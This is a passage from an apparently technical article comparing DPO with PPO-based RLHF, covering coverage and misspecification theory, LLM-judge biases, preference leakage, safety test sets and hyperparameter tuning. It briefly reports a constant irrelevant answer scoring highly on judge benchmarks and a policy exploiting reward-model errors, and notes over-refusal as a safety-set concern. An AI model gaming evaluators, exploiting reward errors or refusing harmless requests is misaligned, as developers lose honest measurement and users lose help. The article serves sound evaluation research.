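DPO then falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implied reward on the reference model's responses. But $C$ has to cover every policy, including one that always writes the reference model's least likely response. It must therefore be at least as large as the number of possible responses, which was $10^{50}$ in the ten-token example, and this makes the guarantee too loose to be informative about an actual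 model.

Global coverage fails completely when the reference model gives some response zero probability. Song and colleagues show that a policy can then imply nearly correct rewards on all the covered responses and still be infinitely far from the reference model, just by moving a little probability from the covered responses to the uncovered one. Unlike the example from Xu and colleagues, this argument doesn't assume completely certain preferences. It does assume that the reference model's probability for the uncovered response is exactly zero, and Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that it's unclear whether DPO would ever return such a policy.

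For online RLHF, Song and colleagues need only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies close to the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy that RLHF produces has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, so policies further away don't matter. This assumption is realistic because teams commonly clip or normalise the scores. DPO's implied reward is the logarithm of a ratio and has no limit.

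Local coverage is a weaker requirement, but it can still be demanding. With scores between $-1$ and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence can reach 20. A policy within that limit could always write a response that has a probability of two in a billion under the reference model, which would make $C$ about 500 million. The theorem is a good reason to expect fewer extreme failures from PPO, but it can't predict how large the difference will be in a given training run.

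Song and colleagues tested the role of the penalty directly with a method called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled responses that the policy samples during training. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% for DPO to 50.5% for HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still scored below published results for PPO on the same task. Part of PPO's advantage may therefore come from applying the penalty to fresh samples, which requires generating responses but no reward model.

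### When the model cannot express the optimum

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can't adjust every probability independently. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its settings can reproduce the process that generated the data.

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the implied reward that best fits the preference probabilities, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. They illustrate the consequences with three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable weight $\theta$. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the middle response above that of the worst lowers the probability of the best.

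The table works this example out at $\beta = 10$, with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare middle and worst | 30.1% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 0.97 |
| DPO, all three comparisons equally common | 34.8% | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.01 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare best and middle | 35.0% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 1.02 |
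| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 35.1% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 1.02 |

When most pairs compare the middle and worst responses, DPO makes the best response less likely and leaves the model worse than before training. None of the labels are misleading, and the reference model gives each of the three responses a third of the probability, so poor coverage isn't the cause either. RLHF avoids the problem because it maximises the average reward of the policy's responses, which falls when the best response becomes less likely.

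The changes look small only because Gopalan and colleagues analyse the setting where a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy trained with DPO on the same unbalanced data would give the middle response almost every time, while one trained with RLHF would almost always give the best one. But the example needs very unbalanced data, and with evenly mixed pairs DPO comes close to the RLHF solution.

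Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to reach the optimum. This is compatible with the guarantee from Song and colleagues, which assumes that DPO's implied reward is nearly accurate on average. No value of $\theta$ satisfies that assumption in this example.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that a fixed dataset moves DPO's target away from the RLHF optimum whenever the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the responses. Its theorem shows that the offline and online losses differ, but the same policy can minimise two different losses. If the policy can match every preference probability and the data include every pair, the same policy minimises the DPO loss regardless of how often each pair appears. Those frequencies matter when the policy cannot match every probability or when some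 pairs are missing.

To reduce the problem, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each training response. A penalty discourages corrections that would change the RLHF solution. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The result shows that DPO's loss could be improved. Because the comparison didn't include PPO, it doesn't show that misspecification explains the gap between DPO and PPO.

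### Which method a limited model favours

A reward model can be too limited as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens in each case with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
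| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

One example covers both of the cases with a clear favourite. Take two good responses with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and suppose a model can only give the bad response a score halfway between those of the good ones. If the policy has this limitation, raising one good response above the bad one pushes the other good one below it. The DPO loss counts both comparisons, so their effects cancel and the bad response keeps a third of the probability. RLHF with a small $\beta$ gives nearly all the probability to one of the good responses, because never producing the other doesn't lower the average reward. Shi and colleagues show that sampling new pairs during DPO training can't always close this gap.

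If the reward model is limited instead, and the policy is unrestricted, the best the reward model can do is give all three responses the same score, so PPO gets no signal to change the policy. DPO skips the reward model and reaches the optimum.

If both models are too limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO again produce equally good policies, though DPO with newly sampled pairs can beat both. If the models' limits differ, which method works better depends on the task.

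It's hard to say which case describes a typical training run. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder, because a reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose every token according to how good the possible continuations are. A policy is therefore more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF. But reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, and a difference like that could favour DPO.

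Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward and froze parts of the policy or the reward model to limit them. RLHF beat an online version of DPO when only the policy was limited, but lost to it when only the reward model was limited. These experiments confirm that such limits can affect which method does better in a language model, but they don't show how limited current models are.

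### Why a reward model might learn more from the same pairs

With finite data, RLHF may have an advantage even if both models could express the right answer. Both methods learn from the same pairs, so the advantage can't come from extra information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, exact RLHF and exact DPO have the same optima, whatever the amount of data or coverage. This equivalence doesn't apply to the coverage result from Song and colleagues, because that result limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implied reward.

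Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage of RLHF by noting that it's often easier to check an answer than to produce one, as with a sudoku. In summarisation, a reward model could predict many preferences from a simple rule, such as whether the summary mentions the main complaint in a customer's letter. A policy has to learn how to write such a summary for any letter. If the rule takes fewer preference pairs to learn than the policy does, the reward model can get it right from data that would still leave DPO's policy uncertain. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

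This argument doesn't require the reward model to be smaller than the policy, because two networks with the same architecture can need different amounts of data if one has a simpler function to learn.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for an artificial task with two-token responses, where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features and there are $n$ preference pairs. Up to constants, the reward model's squared error shrinks as $k\log d/n$ and DPO's as $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$. DPO does worse because its policy also has to represent the value of later tokens, which can depend on all the features even when the reward doesn't.

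The faster rate requires an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical when there are many features to choose from. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the same example, that guarantee becomes weaker than DPO's once there are more than about 14,500 pairs. Real reward models use neither estimator, so the proof supports the idea but does not show how much data RLHF saves. In a small test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, Shi and colleagues found that a separately trained reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

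Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations by training summarisation models with the DPO loss, both online and offline. They report evidence against explaining the whole gap by a better KL penalty, by easier optimisation on fresh samples or by the reward model's ability to use a wider range of data, though they don't rule out that each contributes. This fits with HyPO, which improved on DPO by changing the penalty but still fell short of PPO. If the difference between verifying and generating explains most of the gap, PPO's advantage should be largest on tasks where a good answer is hard to write but easy to recognise, and smaller where judging an answer takes about as much skill as writing it.

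## How alignment quality is scored

Testing whether PPO does better where good answers are easy to recognise requires scoring the answers. People can pick the answers they prefer, language models can do this in their place, programs can check answers against a key, and classifiers can check for harmful text. Any of these methods can show a tie between DPO and PPO even when one is better.

### Human comparison

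A rater sees a prompt and two responses, without knowing which method produced which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. When many language models are compared, a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into one rating per language model, usually on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

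In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. With ties left out, two raters agreed 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. The rater was willing to switch in 34% of these cases, so many votes on close answers are evidently not firm.

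Random rater errors make two methods look more alike than they are. Suppose PPO gives the better answer on 60% of prompts and a rater spots the better answer 80% of the time. PPO then wins $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 56\%$ of the votes on average. Collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards 60%.

Human raters can't penalise an error they don't notice, such as an invented statute in a confident legal answer. Their preferences may also differ from what a developer wants. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model with DPO on Arena votes from 2024, its average safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Human votes are good evidence of which method's answers users prefer, but weak evidence of whether those answers are accurate or safe.

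### Three tests with a language model as judge

Few teams can collect thousands of human votes for every training run, so most use an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses or picks the better one. MT-Bench uses questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity, and kept two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. AlpacaEval 2 uses instructions meant to represent what people typed into an early chatbot demo.

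| Test | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | none | GPT-4 | average grade from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate from five-level verdicts |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | the same, corrected for style |

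All three tests are still in use. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes software released in August 2026 that runs them with any judge the user chooses. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to compare DPO settings.

The judges have changed, however. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies update closed models without notice or withdraw them, and that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which judged a multilingual version of Arena-Hard. A new judge or prompt changes the scores, so a DPO score from a 2024 paper can't be compared with a PPO score computed today. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a checklist of what papers that use LLM judges should report, including the judge's version, the access date, the prompt structure and how the final score was computed. All of these must be the same for both training methods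 in a comparison.

The tests also differ in how small a difference they can detect. Li and colleagues tested 20 leading models from early 2024 and counted the pairs of models whose confidence intervals didn't overlap. These made up 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. Two versions of one model, trained on the same preference pairs with different methods, are usually much closer in quality, so a tie on MT-Bench is hardly any evidence that they are equally good.

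Another weakness of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for this purpose is that they compare each model with a fixed opponent. If a DPO-trained model and a PPO-trained model each win 40% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, one may beat the other head to head, because preferences between texts needn't be transitive. A team that wants to know whether DPO matches PPO should have the judge compare the two models' answers directly.

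### Length bias and its correction

Many judges favour longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Against the model's own standard answers, the concise ones won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. A training method that only taught a model to write more could therefore raise its score substantially on such a test.

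Their correction starts by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts. For an evaluated model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ wins} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{a_m - a_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{c_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(k_m - k_b)\,g_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

- $a_m - a_b$ is the general advantage of the model over the baseline.
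- $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before.
- $c_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
- $g_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard, and $k_m - k_b$ is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

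The correction then sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining prediction over all 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Take two training methods and an instruction for which the instruction term is zero, and let $c_m$ be 1 for both. The first method writes an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the second writes one half a standard deviation shorter:

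| | Model term | Length term | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded method | −0.8 | +0.76 | 49% | 31% |
| Concise method | −0.4 | −0.46 | 30% | 40% |

On the raw figures the long-winded method leads by 19 points. With the length term removed, it trails by 9.

The same reversal occurred on the real leaderboard in March 2024. A system that sampled 16 answers from a DPO-trained Mistral model and kept the best had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus. Its answers were nearly twice as long as Opus's. After the correction for length, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%.

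Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected scores with Chatbot Arena using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correction raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The gain has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be partly due to chance. Li and colleagues got 0.92 for the corrected scores on their 20 leading models, which were harder to rank.

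Some length bias remains after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a Llama 3 model trained with DPO to obey length limits. Changing only the limits moved the model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%, so a gap of a few points between two methods could still come from length.

The length correction can also remove too much. If training with PPO leads a model to add a caveat that the user needs, its answers get both longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of the improvement to length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplification. A tie after correction may hide a real advantage, so it makes sense to report the corrected and uncorrected win rates along with the average answer length.

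Arena-Hard has a similar correction that also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7.

### How far judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. This result did much to persuade researchers to accept LLM judges. But the six models being judged included both GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, whose answers are easy to tell apart. For the most evenly matched pairs, agreement fell to about 70%.

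Lushtaku and colleagues tested a range of judges, most of them built on models from 2025 and 2026, on 20 strong models that are close in quality. They measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.08, for an older model fine-tuned as a judge, to 0.17. If there were only two possible verdicts and both were equally common, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreeing less than 60% of the time. The researchers did only slightly better when they labelled 200 comparisons themselves, with a kappa of 0.2.

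Errors on single comparisons partly cancel when a judge ranks whole models, but the rankings were unreliable too. The older judge's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, and the other judges' correlations were between 0.67 and 0.78. Even for the best judge, the confidence interval went from 0.47 to 0.92. The default judge's Elo estimates, based on the same kind of comparisons, were off by an average of 54 points per model. A true gap of that size would give the better model a win rate of about 58%. Researchers comparing training methods are often looking for a smaller gap.

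### Position, self-preference and style

Some of a judge's errors are systematic, such as position bias. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured the second in 5%. An early version of Claude was consistent in only 24%. Those judges are obsolete, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds that order affects the verdicts of models that judge text together with images.

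The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it turns every inconsistent verdict into a tie, which again makes two similar methods look equal. It can also lower accuracy, as it did by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) on examples designed to mislead them. The paper also found that length bias varies by judge. Three models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. If DPO and PPO produce answers of different lengths, the choice of judge can decide which wins.

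Evidence of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is more mixed. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to be conclusive. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same leaderboard. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%, but all three judges ranked the five models compared in the same order. Self-preference matters less when comparing DPO with PPO, because both policies start from the same model and any resemblance to the judge mostly cancels out.

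An answer's style may affect the verdict of the model judging it. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness as well as giving an overall verdict. Averaged across four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style affects the verdict, since a judge's overall assessment of an answer may instead influence its style rating.

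Their second experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers. They took the responses of the top-scoring model in their set, altered every one in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland and repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

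A person might also forgive one wrong fact in a long answer more readily than open rudeness. Still, a method that made a model less accurate in this way would lower its score far less than one that made it terse, and developers would rarely want to trade accuracy for length. In an extreme case, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question achieved a corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and similarly high scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

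Using several judges helps a little. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Spearman correlation with human rankings was 0.965, compared with 0.932 and 0.952 for the two separately. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges rank nine DPO settings. The judges' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When judges agree, the result is not due to the quirks of a single judge, but it could still reflect a bias they share.

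### When the judge also labelled the training pairs

Many teams use an AI model to label their preference pairs and then use the same model, or a closely related one, to judge the results. The method that best reproduces the labeller's preferences then scores highest, even where those preferences have nothing to do with quality.

Suppose the labeller that supplied the training preferences also scores the trained models' answers, giving points for substance and extra points for bulleted lists. PPO's answers earn 7 for substance and 1 for lists, and DPO's earn 6 and 2. Both total 8, so the result is a tie, although a judge that ignored lists would put PPO ahead. With slightly different numbers, this circular test would put DPO ahead, and it could also show a difference between methods whose answers are equal in substance.

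In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how large such an effect can be. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other. To score leakage for a pair of copies, the researchers calculated the percentage by which each copy's win rate from its own teacher exceeded its average win rate from the pair's two teachers. The leakage score is the average of those two percentages.

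With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, the score on Arena-Hard was 37%. At that score, a copy of the student with an average win rate of 50% would win 68.5% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 31.5% of those judged by the other teacher. With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, the scores were close to zero, so the size of the effect is hard to predict from which models are used.

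These students imitated whole answers. A preference label only marks one of two answers as better, so it probably passes on less of the labeller's style. But both DPO and PPO train the policy to produce more of whatever the labeller preferred, so some of that style likely carries over. A judge from another model family reduces the problem, and a sample of human comparisons gives a check that doesn't depend on any AI labeller.

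### A gold reward model as evaluator

Researchers sometimes introduce this circularity deliberately. They choose one reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. The gold model labels the preference pairs. DPO trains a model directly on these pairs, while PPO trains one against a second reward model, the proxy, which is fitted to the same pairs. The gold model then scores new answers from both trained models. Shi and colleagues used a similar setup, with a harmlessness scorer as the true reward.

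This design gives exact scores for any number of answers, so it is well suited to studying over-optimisation. A researcher can plot the gold score against the KL divergence from the reference model and see where further training starts to lower the score. The design can also show whether DPO learns the gold model's preferences as well as PPO does from the same number of pairs.

Scoring with a gold model can't show that people would find the two policies equally good, because the gold model is a neural network that makes errors on unfamiliar text. If it shares an architecture and pre-training data with PPO's proxy, both may give the same bad answers high scores, and PPO would then score well by exploiting their shared error. A gold model that had no part in the labelling is a more independent evaluator, but the evaluation still measures closeness to one model's scores.

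Picking a gold model by its accuracy on known pairs is also risky. Ivison and colleagues compared two reward models, one trained on a wider mix of data than the other. The model with the wider mix scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test for reward models, while the other scored 61.0. Yet the policy trained with the higher-scoring model using PPO did slightly worse across their 11 tests, scoring 61.6 instead of 62.2. That experiment used the reward models for training, but the same problem applies to a gold model, which has to score answers unlike the pairs used to measure its accuracy.

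### Tests with fixed answers

For some tasks, a program can compare the model's output with a known answer or a rule. GSM8K consists of school maths problems with a single numerical answer. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. IFEval contains instructions that code can verify, such as a minimum number of words. All three produce a percentage score that the model's writing style doesn't affect.

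Such tests cover errors that LLM judges miss. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve on its own. When they showed it a solution it had worked out separately, it failed in 3 of 20.

Scores on fixed-answer tests can also move in the opposite direction from a judge's scores. Feuer and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on conversations from the Magpie dataset and then applied DPO. The model's score on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge, rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

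But each test covers a narrow skill. A response can meet IFEval's word count and still be useless, and a correct number on GSM8K doesn't show that the explanation was clear. Scores may also differ because of how models present their work. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO wrote out their reasoning on maths problems far more often than those trained with DPO, which may explain part of PPO's lead on those problems.

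A tie between DPO and PPO is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. When Ivison and colleagues applied DPO with 14 different datasets, the models' scores for factual knowledge all stayed within about a point of each other. DPO and PPO will nearly always tie on a measure that preference training barely affects. A simple check is to include the SFT model in the comparison. If its score is indistinguishable from those of both trained policies, equal scores for DPO and PPO are weak evidence that the two methods align models equally well.

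### Safety sets

A safety set contains prompts that invite harmful or prejudiced answers, and a classifier, a judge or a person counts the bad responses. Ivison and colleagues used ToxiGen, which checks for hateful text about particular groups, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

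Averaging scores on unsafe and harmless requests can hide a difference between methods. If one model refuses 95% of unsafe requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, and another refuses 80% and answers 85%, both average 82.5%. To support a claim of equal safety, a comparison has to report the two rates separately, with a margin for each. The result still covers only the kinds of request in the test set, and people who want harmful answers can rephrase a request or build up to it over several turns.

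## Tuning, random seeds and the statistics of calling two methods equal

A claim that DPO matches PPO is about training methods, but benchmarks score finished models. The same method can produce a good or bad model, depending on its settings and on chance. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning both methods equally well, accounting for chance, and using a statistical test that can support a claim of equality.

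### How unequal tuning creates or hides a gap

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training starts. DPO's main ones are $\beta$ and the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model's weights.

Mahadik and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO at many combinations of the two settings. The best combination beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model it started from was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. The worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

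Suppose a PPO-trained version of this model scored 100 Elo points above the same SFT model. If the 176 points are the gain at the best settings, PPO would trail the best DPO model by 76 points and win 39% of comparisons. It would lead the worst DPO model by 219 points and win 78%. Settings in between would produce a tie. A researcher who tuned PPO carefully but ran DPO once, with settings copied from another paper, could get any of these results. Uneven tuning can also favour DPO, since PPO is sensitive to its hyperparameters too, as *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes.

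Trying more settings raises a method's best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose all runs are equally good, but each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about that of a win rate measured on 805 prompts. On average, the best of 5 runs will score 2.1 points too high and the best of 20 will score 3.4 points too high, so a method with 20 runs will seem 1.3 points better than an equally good one with 5. Testing all runs on the same prompts makes the effect smaller, because the runs share some of the error.

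Published improvements are often about this size. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports that two variants of DPO beat the original by 0.3 to 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A reader needs to know how many hyperparameter settings were tried for each method before crediting such a gain to the method itself.

### DPO settings across model sizes and datasets

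The 4-billion-parameter experiment was part of a much larger study from October 2026, in which Mahadik and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 preference pairs each. They tried between 10 and 18 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ per size, including nine that were the same for every model. They then scored the models on four chat tests with an LLM judge and seven tests with fixed answers, and repeated the chat tests with a second judge. Including experiments on three Llama models and a second dataset, the work took 11,849 hours on H100 chips, not counting SFT or failed jobs.

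Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss (the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training) would take the least compute, but it worked badly. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 is the worst, these settings averaged 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the fixed-answer tests. For the smallest model, they were the worst of all on the chat tests.

A low loss doesn't reliably predict good overall scores, partly because the loss depends on $\beta$, so losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable. But even among runs with the same $\beta$ and different learning rates, the rank correlation between low loss and good overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the model sizes. Another possible reason is that the loss can keep falling while the model shifts towards responses that aren't in any of the preference pairs.

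The best settings also depend on the benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was $4\times10^{-7}$ on the chat tests and ten times higher on the fixed-answer tests. The four chat tests gave mostly similar rankings of the settings, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, but the rankings from the fixed-answer tests hardly agreed. If researchers tune DPO for chat and PPO for exam questions, each method will tend to look better at what it was tuned for.

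Teams often tune on a small model and copy the settings to a larger one, which was risky here. On the chat tests, the nine shared settings ranked similarly for the two smallest models and fairly similarly among the three largest, but each smaller model's ranking was negatively correlated with each larger model's. When all eleven benchmarks were included, the best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst of the nine for the 4-billion-parameter model.

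Settings also transferred badly between datasets. The researchers repeated the nine shared settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table gives the result of taking the best settings from one dataset and using them on the other, again with 0 as the best of the nine and 1 as the worst:

| Model size | First dataset's settings on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback's settings on the first dataset |
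|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On UltraFeedback, every model did best with the highest of the three learning rates. The smaller dataset gave about 469 updates per run instead of 2,031, so each update may have had to be larger to move the policy as far. If so, a data-matched comparison that halves the dataset without retuning the learning rate could make DPO appear to need more data than it does.

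Choosing settings with a short trial on the actual model was more reliable than taking them from elsewhere. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, the setting ranked first at that point also finished first.

The study's main weakness is that it trained each setting with only one random seed, so some of the differences between settings are luck. If all 16 settings in the published 4-billion-parameter comparison were equally good and each Elo score had a random error of 20 points, the best and worst would still be about 70 points apart on average. The observed gap is 295 points. Errors would have to exceed 80 points to produce a gap that large, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. The order of neighbouring settings is much less certain, and so are correlations calculated from only nine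 settings.

### A fair search, and whether to count its cost

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tested a method that runs DPO or SimPO once, then starts again from the original model and uses the first trained model as the reference. They searched for settings in two stages. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of $\beta$, then tried the two best with four other learning rates. This took 15 runs, whereas trying every combination would have taken 35. SimPO also has a target for the margin between the two responses. They tried every combination of this target and $\beta$ in the first stage, which brought SimPO's total to 20 runs.

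Searching separately for each model and method was worthwhile, because the best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.005 on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and 0.05 on the instruction-tuned version. A single shared value would have put DPO at a disadvantage on at least one of them.

The search could also have missed good settings. Its first stage can eliminate a value of $\beta$ that works well only with a different learning rate, which is why Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching the two together. They also advise extending the range when the best value lies at its edge. In the search by Pan and colleagues, DPO's best $\beta$ was the lowest value tried on both base models, and SimPO's was the highest on all four models, so better values may lie outside the range for either method.

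Pan and colleagues don't report which score they used to pick the winning settings. If it came from the same tests as their final results, those results partly reflect the luck of picking the best of many runs. To avoid this, a team can choose settings on one set of prompts, retrain with the winning settings and new seeds, and report scores on prompts not used to choose the settings. Both methods should get the same search budget, measured in either runs or chip-hours.

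Counting the tuning search can change which method uses less compute. In the example above, one DPO run takes about 12 chip-hours and one PPO run about 24. A 15-run search for DPO takes about 180 chip-hours, enough for seven PPO runs. DPO uses less compute overall only if it needs fewer than twice as many runs as PPO.

The final training run can be a small part of the total compute time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues spent 1,787 hours training 18 settings, or about 99 hours each, and another 723 hours on evaluation. A paper that reported only the time for its best run would leave out about 96% of that total. Pan and colleagues gave plain DPO a second pass over the data to match the two training runs their method needs. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, DPO scored 35.2 with the second pass and their method scored 39.3. But their method needs a tuned DPO model before its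 own tuning can begin, so it takes about 30 tuning runs, compared with 15 for DPO.

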